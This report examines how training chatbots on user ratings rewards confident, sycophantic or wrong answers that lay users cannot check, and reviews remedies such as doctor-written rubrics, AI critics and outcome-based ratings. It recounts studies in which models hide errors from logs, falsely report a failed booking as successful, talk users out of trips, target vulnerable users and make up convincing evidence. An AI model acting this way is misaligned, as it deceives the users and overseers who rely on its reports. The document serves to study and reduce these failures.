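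The people who could gain the most from that advice may not get the best version of it. Stanford GSB, the business school of one of Choukhmane's co-authors, notes that the quality of the advice varies substantially with the prompts people write. Someone who doesn't know that a debt's interest rate matters may leave it out of the prompt, just as a patient may not mention a medicine.

Some of a chatbot's medical mistakes can still seriously harm people who have no regular doctor. Someone with a mild rash who is told to see a dermatologist she can't afford is roughly where she started, but someone with the early signs of a stroke who is told to rest may stay away from an emergency department that would have treated him. For emergencies, chatbot advice should therefore be compared with professional care, even for people who can't get an ordinary appointment.

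## What user ratings reward when users cannot see errors

In Shekar and colleagues' study, doctors graded the medical answers, so the researchers could tell when lay readers had approved a low-accuracy one. A developer who collected the same approvals without the doctors' grades would have to treat those answers as good and would train the chatbot to give more like them.

### How a rating changes a model

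For preference training, people choose between two answers or give one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose the electrician sees two replies about her father's knee. One recommends ibuprofen and explains the dose. The other asks what else he takes and suggests calling a pharmacist. She prefers the first because it answers her question. The developer receives her vote for the wrong answer and can't tell from it that she knew nothing about warfarin.

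The developer then fits the scoring model, called a reward model, so that the differences between its scores match people's choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people choose answer A over answer B half the time, the two answers' scores are equal. If they choose A four times out of five, A scores about 1.4 higher. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, based on what the rated ones had in common. If people tended to choose confident answers, a confident answer about a lease will score well too.

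Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Small differences in score can therefore greatly change how the chatbot behaves.

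Shapira and colleagues use this formula to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Light training does this if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Heavier training can do it even if agreeable answers score worse on average, if a few of them score extremely high. But this kind of training only amplifies what a model already does some of the time, so the problem should be smaller on questions the model knows well, where it almost never endorses the mistake to begin with. In their experiments, agreeable answers often scored higher, and training changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

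### When confidence earns more than hedging

Whether raters reward a confident answer or a cautious one depends on how many errors they catch. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a chatbot can answer a certain kind of hard question confidently, in which case it is right 70% of the time, or it can hedge. Raters approve a confident answer with probability 0.9 if it looks right to them and 0.1 if they catch an error. They approve a hedged answer with probability 0.70. If the detection rate is d, the approval rate for confident answers is

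0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × [0.1d + 0.9(1 − d)] = 0.9 − 0.24d

| Detection rate | Approval of confident answers | Approval of hedged answers | Favoured by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.684 | 0.70 | Hedging |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.876 | 0.70 | Confidence |

Raters who catch 90% of errors favour hedging by less than 2 percentage points, while raters who catch 10% favour confidence by nearly 18. If a chatbot starts out hedging half the time and is trained with these approval rates as scores and β set to 10, it would hedge 54% of the time after training on the first group and 15% after training on the second. With β set to 20, the figures would be 58% and 3%.

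The approval rate for hedged answers is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, but its argument is conceptual and includes no new measurement of the penalty. If raters approved of hedged answers as often as confident ones that look right, hedging would earn more approval than answering confidently whenever raters caught any errors.

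The model's accuracy also matters. If confident answers were right 95% of the time, their approval rate would be 0.9 − 0.04d, higher than that of hedged answers even if raters caught every error. That is a good result for most questions, because answers this reliable need little hedging. But a 5% chance of error is worth a warning when the question is about a drug interaction, and a thumbs-up there counts the same as one for a recipe.

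Training on user ratings can also discourage a chatbot from asking the questions that bring out facts like the father's warfarin. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trains chatbots, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked for clarification and reacted instead to the final, concrete answer. As a result, a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

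### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, provide a more general theory. In their model, a rater sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the result by how good it seems. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues compare this with the behaviour that really is best and define two ways in which it can be worse:

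- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the AI's performance by more than they would if it behaved in the best way, and its behaviour looks better to them than the best behaviour would.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the AI's performance by less than they would if it behaved in the best way, but it does a worse job.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and a rater evaluates it by reading a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or hide it. When the log is blank, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation. A trusting rater assumes it never tried and prefers the blank log to one with an error, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

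Overjustification happens when raters are too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, and a suspicious rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped it. Training then favours long, detailed logs, although the rater would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

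If training settles on behaviour that isn't the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the rater, the result must involve at least one of these failures. The proof of this assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, despite the name of the first failure.

The theory applies even though a lay user can read every word of a chatbot's answer. The electrician would see the same reassuring paragraph whether or not the two drugs were safe together, just as the rater sees the same blank log. If the electrician approves the wrong answer, she rewards deceptive inflation. If she distrusts short answers, she may instead reward a correct answer padded with citations and caveats she doesn't need.

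### Models trained on fallible approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with human judges whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. The study used two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

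For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
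|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing, but their accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than a coin toss. The last two rows also give the detection rate, which fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. The worked example treats this rate as fixed, but these results suggest that training can lower it, which would further increase the reward for confidence in the example.

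Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, but its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) seriously challenges these results. Its review of the original code found that in the reading task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw only a short opening part. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could not learn to answer correctly in those cases but could still learn to sound correct.

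Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two set-ups. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short.

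The missing story is less of a problem for conclusions about lay users than for conclusions about preference training in general. Wen and colleagues said that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either. Developers could give a paid rater the story, but a user who rates an answer about warfarin doesn't know the pharmacology. Withholding the story from the model is harder to defend, since current chatbots usually know more about drug interactions than the people asking. Neither team ran the experiment that would matter most here, in which the model has the information and the rater does not.

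*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the original claim with a different test. After preference training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true statements chosen to mislead. This suggests the effect doesn't depend entirely on the flaws Chandna and colleagues found.

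### Training on feedback from users

Wen and colleagues studied paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that learn from their own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users. In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the failure. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

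Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to identify harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. They found this behavior harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

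In another scenario, users discussed personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged them, while treating everyone else appropriately. Paid raters are harder to single out because the model usually has no information about them, whereas users' messages reveal a good deal, including how much they know. In principle, a chatbot could learn to be careful with people who write like pharmacists and careless with everyone else, though Williams and colleagues did not test this.

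The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't measure how often real people do so. Readers can reasonably doubt that many would in therapy conversations. The booking result requires a weaker assumption, because even a sensible person will thank a chatbot for a booking they believe exists.

### What happened in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

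This is good evidence that user ratings can affect a major product, but weaker evidence of how much they affected this one. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

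Before release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. Because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win user approval, that approval could not serve as an independent check.

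OpenAI recognised the problem within days, but the problem was flattery, which people can see. If an update had instead made the chatbot slightly more confident and slightly less accurate about drug interactions, few users would have noticed anything to complain about.

### Ratings of conversations that may mislead people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this pattern in ratings of Claude. They studied conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In these conversations, the chatbot usually agreed with what the user already believed and only rarely invented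 facts.

Sharma and colleagues then had Claude label more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. They found the same pattern in every subject area.

The exceptions fit the idea that people penalise the problems they notice. In conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Users in the second group often expressed regret, such as by saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me". Users who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it.

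This comparison is partly circular, because regret was one of the signs Claude looked for, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed may also give more thumbs-ups in general. Still, if users had noticed these problems and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

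### Why more ratings do not remove the bias

Collecting more ratings averages out random disagreement between raters, but doesn't correct a weakness they share. In the worked example, raters who catch 10% of errors approve 87.6% of confident answers. With 100 ratings, the measured approval rate might be anywhere from about 81% to 94%. With 10,000, it would be within a percentage point of 87.6%, making the developer more certain that confidence is better, even though well-informed raters would approve only 68.4% of the same answers.

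The ratings developers receive are not a random sample either. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that people also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.

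Many of the ratings concern matters of taste, which the user can judge best, so the data don't show that people mostly rate answers they can't check. But a reward model that learns what people like from these ratings will also score answers about medicines. If ratings of medical and legal answers come mainly from lay users, adding more of them will reinforce the same mistake.

Timing makes this worse because people rate an answer when they read it, and the electrician's father might not start bleeding until the following week. Even if she then connects the bleeding to the answer, she has no reason to find the old conversation and change her rating.

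Users who catch an error may be annoyed, and so more likely to leave a rating than satisfied users, which would reduce the advantage of confident answers. In the worked example, with a detection rate of 10%, users who caught an error would need to leave ratings about eleven times as often as everyone else before that advantage disappeared.

Knowing exactly what raters can and can't see would help, but it wouldn't always be enough. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited ratings and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, two different goals can sometimes fit all the ratings equally well. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can establish how much the rater would mind that setting.

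Ratings are still useful, because people can tell whether a reply was rude, ignored their question or produced a program that crashed. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The problem is thumbs-ups for answers that users had no way to judge.

### How much weight companies give to user ratings

Companies do not train chatbots on user ratings alone, which answers much of the concern about what those ratings reward. OpenAI says that when choosing reward signals it considers several factors, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written principles and liked by users. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correct answers directly with a proof checker or a set of tests. Sharma and colleagues note that developers also train on examples generated from written principles, although human feedback still plays a central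 role.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues provides the best evidence that other signals can offset user approval. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The reward model evidently hadn't learned the preference for them seen in the raw ratings. But it didn't discourage them either, so it would not have corrected a chatbot that already gave such replies.

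The effect of a small weight depends on how strong the other signals are. Suppose a developer takes a weighted average of the ratings from the two groups in the worked example. The well-informed raters favour hedging slightly, so the other group would need only about 8% of the weight to make the average favour confidence. If the well-informed raters favoured hedging by 10 percentage points, the other group would need about 36%.

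Little is publicly known about how much weight developers give to user ratings. OpenAI did not say how much it gave them in the GPT-4o update. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta decided models of user feedback were too easy to exploit for direct training, and used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers.

Han and colleagues published the exact weights given to helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions in three experimental versions of a chatbot at Meta. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, while the weight for Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with the version that gave Love reactions no weight, real users gave 9.7% more of them when the weight was 0.1 (about 9% of the total) and 28% more when it was 0.3 (about 23%). The helpfulness score fell in both versions, and fell further with the higher weight. The safety score fell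 by a similar amount in both. When training pushed too hard for Love reactions, the chatbot began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

In these experiments, annotators following written guidelines assigned the helpfulness score. They probably judged more carefully than ordinary users, but an annotator who knows no pharmacology is still a layperson when judging an answer about warfarin. User ratings and annotator scores can therefore look independent but miss the same errors.

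User ratings can also affect which model people get even if they aren't used in training. Han and colleagues found that predicted Love reactions closely tracked the real ones across ten versions of the chatbot. They suggest using the predictions, alongside checks on helpfulness and factual accuracy, to block releases that users would like less. This rule would count against releasing a more cautious model if it caught more of its own mistakes but got fewer Love reactions from people who never saw those mistakes.

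## Better training signals for questions users cannot judge

The electrician's thumbs-up does not show whether an answer about ibuprofen is safe, so the developer needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. That signal has to come from someone else, or from the electrician once she knows more.

### Rubrics written by doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria that doctors wrote. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met. To illustrate with invented points, a doctor's rubric for the electrician's question might give 5 points for asking what else her father takes and 3 for explaining the dose, and take away 8 for recommending ibuprofen without asking. The reply she preferred, which recommends ibuprofen and explains the dose, would score −5, while the reply that asks about her father's other medicines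 would score 5.

A model can do the grading instead of a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 doctors took part in HealthBench, and that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded answers, it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other (55% to 75%). Doctors can therefore write the criteria once, and a model can apply them to the answers of every later chatbot. A developer can use the scores to compare chatbots or to reward good answers in training, but needs separate questions for each purpose, because a chatbot trained on a rubric will do well on that rubric.

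OpenAI still tests new models this way. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the GPT-6.1 Terra model, has sections on HealthBench and on a newer test for mental health conversations. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the newer test, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

Doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of their marks, usually two for each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and found that the doctors split on 22.5% of the pairings. If the doctors had given the same proportion of passes at random, any two would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so their agreement is better than chance but far from complete. Differences in how strictly doctors mark explain little of the disagreement. Doctors were much more likely to disagree when the user's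 question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, in cases about whether the chatbot sought enough context, which is the behaviour that would have brought out the father's warfarin.

Disagreement among experts is still a smaller problem than agreement among people who cannot see the error. If each doctor independently got 13% of marks wrong, two doctors would disagree about 23% of the time, close to the real figure, but a majority of three would be wrong only about 5% of the time. If lay raters each independently missed 90% of errors, a majority of three would miss about 97%.

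However, some disagreements aren't mistakes. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. It separates cases that doctors agree on from ambiguous ones, and does not assign the ambiguous ones a single right answer. A developer could do the same in training by penalising an answer only if most doctors would reject it.

Ranking answers may be harder for doctors than scoring them against criteria. In *DischargeBench* (2026), doctors assessed conversations in which a chatbot explained care instructions to simulated patients leaving hospital. They largely agreed on how good the conversations were (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on which were better (0.21, where 1 means identical rankings). This matters because preference training usually relies on comparisons.

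Rubrics require expert time, which limits how widely they can be used. If each took two minutes, the marks that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed would have taken about 2,000 hours of doctors' time, and they cover 34 criteria in one field. Rubrics for questions about leases need lawyers in every jurisdiction where tenants use the chatbot, and someone has to revise them when the law changes.

### Raters with an AI critic

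A developer can also keep ordinary raters and give them a model that looks for mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, to critique computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of it. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a critique that found the bug from one that only sounded thorough.

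CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When contractors reviewed these answers alongside a critique that reported a problem, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison may overstate the benefit of critiques, because the contractors who had them saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. It is still good evidence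 that raters miss serious errors that they can recognise once someone points them out.

In the other 76% of those cases, CriticGPT had raised a false alarm or a lesser problem. It sometimes invented bugs, and settings that made it catch more real bugs also made it report more false ones. Contractors working with the critic produced fewer false reports than the critic alone, because they could delete comments they thought were wrong.

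False alarms become more of a problem as chatbots improve. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 40 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. A programmer can dismiss many false alarms about code by reading it. Lay raters have a harder time with a false warning about a medicine, although a specific warning gives them something to look up.

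McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better chatbots. They did not test this by training a chatbot on the assisted ratings.

Later experiments suggest that raters do better when they see a model's evidence than when they see its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The workers could search the web, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% if people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found.

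When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised individual workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and it did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 86%, when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. In a later round, after the workers had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output lowered their accuracy.

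The gains were much smaller across a wider range of questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined judgments from people and GPT-5-mini on questions that included expert science, long documents and spotting deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions.

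Xu and colleagues also took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17 points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points on questions it got wrong. If a lay rater with an AI assistant mostly repeats the assistant's judgment, the developer could get nearly the same signal from the assistant alone. An AI critic is probably more useful to a pharmacist than to a lay rater, because a pharmacist can tell which of its warnings are real.

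### Answers trained to be checkable

A developer can train the chatbot to write answers that are easier to check, instead of improving the rater. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

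Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models together. The larger one, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, predicted whether they were correct. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned from a mixture of right and wrong solutions, with the known answers showing which were which.
2. The prover practised in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

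The next verifier also trained on the prover's latest misleading solutions. Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, although the prover had trained only against a small model.

The final prover was much more accurate than the starting model and just as easy to check, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest it may be avoidable if one model works out the answer by any method and another is trained to turn the working into a clear justification.

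The method works for arithmetic partly because the problem and solution contain everything a reader needs to check the answer. If a solution gives 38 as the number of eggs in 3 boxes of 12, a careful reader can catch the mistake. The claim that ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding can be stated just as clearly, and every later step can follow from it, but a reader who doesn't know the pharmacology can't see that it is false. The training could still help with advice that is most likely to go wrong in its reasoning, such as whether to pay off a credit card or put the money in savings, because the user can supply the interest rates and follow the calculation.

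### Why automatic checks do not carry over to advice

Kirchner and colleagues also needed problems with known answers. Such problems are common in mathematics, where a computer can check each solution, but rare among requests for advice.

One difficulty is that the right answer can depend on something the user never mentioned, such as the father's warfarin, which no program can work out from the question alone. Another is that competent professionals give different advice on some questions, such as how soon to see a doctor about a mild symptom. The law also differs between places and changes over time, so a correct answer about a tenant's deposit may be wrong elsewhere or become outdated.

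Software can sometimes check parts of an answer that the user cannot. It could look up a pair of drugs in an interaction database, confirm that a cited statute exists, or recalculate the interest on a debt. A developer could reward the chatbot for getting these parts right, but would have to avoid rewarding it for leaving out checkable statements. For example, an answer that recommends ibuprofen without mentioning warfarin contains no drug pair to look up, so it would pass unless the check also required the chatbot to ask about other medicines.

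### Ratings after the outcome

The electrician would rate the ibuprofen answer differently if she knew that her father would bleed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this idea by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate a conversation. For example, a shopper might tell a chatbot that she needs an 8K television, then buy a model that the chatbot wrongly says is 8K. In ordinary preference training, she rates the chatbot at this point, when she may be delighted, but with RLHS she first learns that the television isn't 8K.

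In theory the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using a larger language model to simulate users and outcomes. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, and told buyers afterwards whether the product met their requirements.

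| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

From immediate ratings alone, a developer would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Yet people using the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, which counted as 0. The second chatbot also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although its training had covered only shopping.

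These results are strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but shopping is an unusually easy case for the method. The simulation had a full list of each product's features, so it could reveal that the television lacked 8K resolution. To simulate the father's week on ibuprofen correctly, a model has to account for the danger of taking the drug with warfarin. If it makes the same mistake as the chatbot, the simulated father will come to no harm and the wrong answer will get a good rating.

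Training on real outcomes would avoid that problem. A chatbot could ask the electrician a week later how her father was, much as Anthropic proposes to interview people after they receive guidance. But luck makes the replies hard to interpret. Suppose 1% of people come to harm after good advice on some question and 3% after bad advice. A developer would need replies from about 760 people for each kind of advice to tell the two kinds apart reliably, and the people who came to harm might be the least likely to reply. Follow-up should work better for disputes about money, because a tenant who loses her claim for missing a deadline will usually learn why.

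Developers might do better to ask users whether they have since consulted a professional, and what the professional said. Many users do consult one, according to KFF's polling. A pharmacist's warning could reveal a chatbot's error before it harmed anyone, and the developer would not have to pay for the pharmacist's time. None of the experiments described here tested this approach. The replies would also underrepresent people who can't reach a professional and people whom the chatbot wrongly told they didn't need one.

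### Grading against written principles

A developer can also write down how a chatbot should behave and have a model grade the chatbot's answers against that description. Anthropic did this in 2026 to reduce sycophancy. In its study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. For example, after hearing only one side, it might agree that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them.

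Anthropic identified how users had pushed Claude into flattering replies, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships that followed the same patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The grading did not depend on users noticing or disliking the flattery.

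Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in the other areas of personal guidance, which the new training conversations had not covered.

Anthropic says it cannot determine how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between one model and the next and it had no comparison model trained without the data. It could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with the artificial conversations and one without. The test used conversations that had gone wrong before, so the results do not show how often the new models flatter people in ordinary use. A Claude model graded sycophancy, so any flattery that Claude tends to overlook could have gone uncorrected in training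 and uncounted in the test.

Written principles work better against bad conduct than against factual errors. A grader can see from a transcript that a chatbot praised a plan it knew little about, or recommended a painkiller without asking what else the patient took. A rule requiring that question would have been enough in the electrician's case. But a principle telling the chatbot to be accurate won't help if the grader wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

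### What a developer could do now

Developers could combine these methods with the ratings they already collect by giving less weight to raters who are unlikely to notice errors and by having experts audit a sample of answers. None of the experiments above directly tested either proposal.

To weight ratings, a developer first has to estimate how often each rater catches errors in each subject. It could show volunteers some answers with planted errors and count how many they catch. It should not rely on people's confidence, which often doesn't match their knowledge. The electrician's ratings would then count for a lot on wiring and very little on medicines. The weights should apply only to ratings of accuracy, not of tone or relevance.

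Giving modestly more weight to well-informed raters would not stop training from favouring confident answers over hedged ones. In the worked example, raters who catch 90% of errors approve 68.4% of confident answers, raters who catch 10% approve 87.6%, and both approve 70% of hedged answers. If nine in ten ratings come from the less informed group and each well-informed rating counts nine times as much, in proportion to the detection rates, the weighted approval of confident answers is 78%, still above the 70% for hedged ones. Each well-informed rating would have to count about 100 times as much to reverse this. On questions like the one about warfarin, the developer might as well ignore lay judgments of accuracy and get the training signal from another source.

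An audit would show where that is necessary. Doctors could grade 1,000 randomly chosen medical answers that users had approved, without knowing which model wrote them. At ten minutes each, this would take about 170 hours. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the developer would learn the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points and have about 50 examples of errors that users missed. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 6% after an update would take about 8,000 answers from each version. Giving both versions the same questions would make smaller changes easier to detect.

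The developer could find more errors for the same money by sending experts the answers most likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues got better results by sending the AI's least confident judgments to people, and McAleese and colleagues found more problems when they prioritized answers with highly rated critiques. But some of the audited answers should still be chosen at random. If the chatbot says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and neither the critic nor the user catches the error, a doctor will review the answer only if it is picked at random.

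## How models should tell lay users they are unsure

If an answer about ibuprofen has a good chance of being wrong, the electrician needs to know before her father takes a tablet. To warn her, the model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and put that estimate into words she will interpret correctly.

The model's estimate of its uncertainty, its wording, and the user's understanding can each fail even when the other two are sound. Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin. The model may wrongly put the chance that this is safe at 95%, and so report little doubt. It may put the chance at 60% and still write a confident paragraph. Or it may advise her to consult a healthcare professional, but she has seen that advice under so many answers that she no longer notices it. Developers can improve the estimate and the wording through training, but they can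 find out what lay users understand only by studying them.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use those probabilities to measure its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

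These estimates help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, the right one had the higher confidence estimate 75% to 78% of the time, against 50% by chance.

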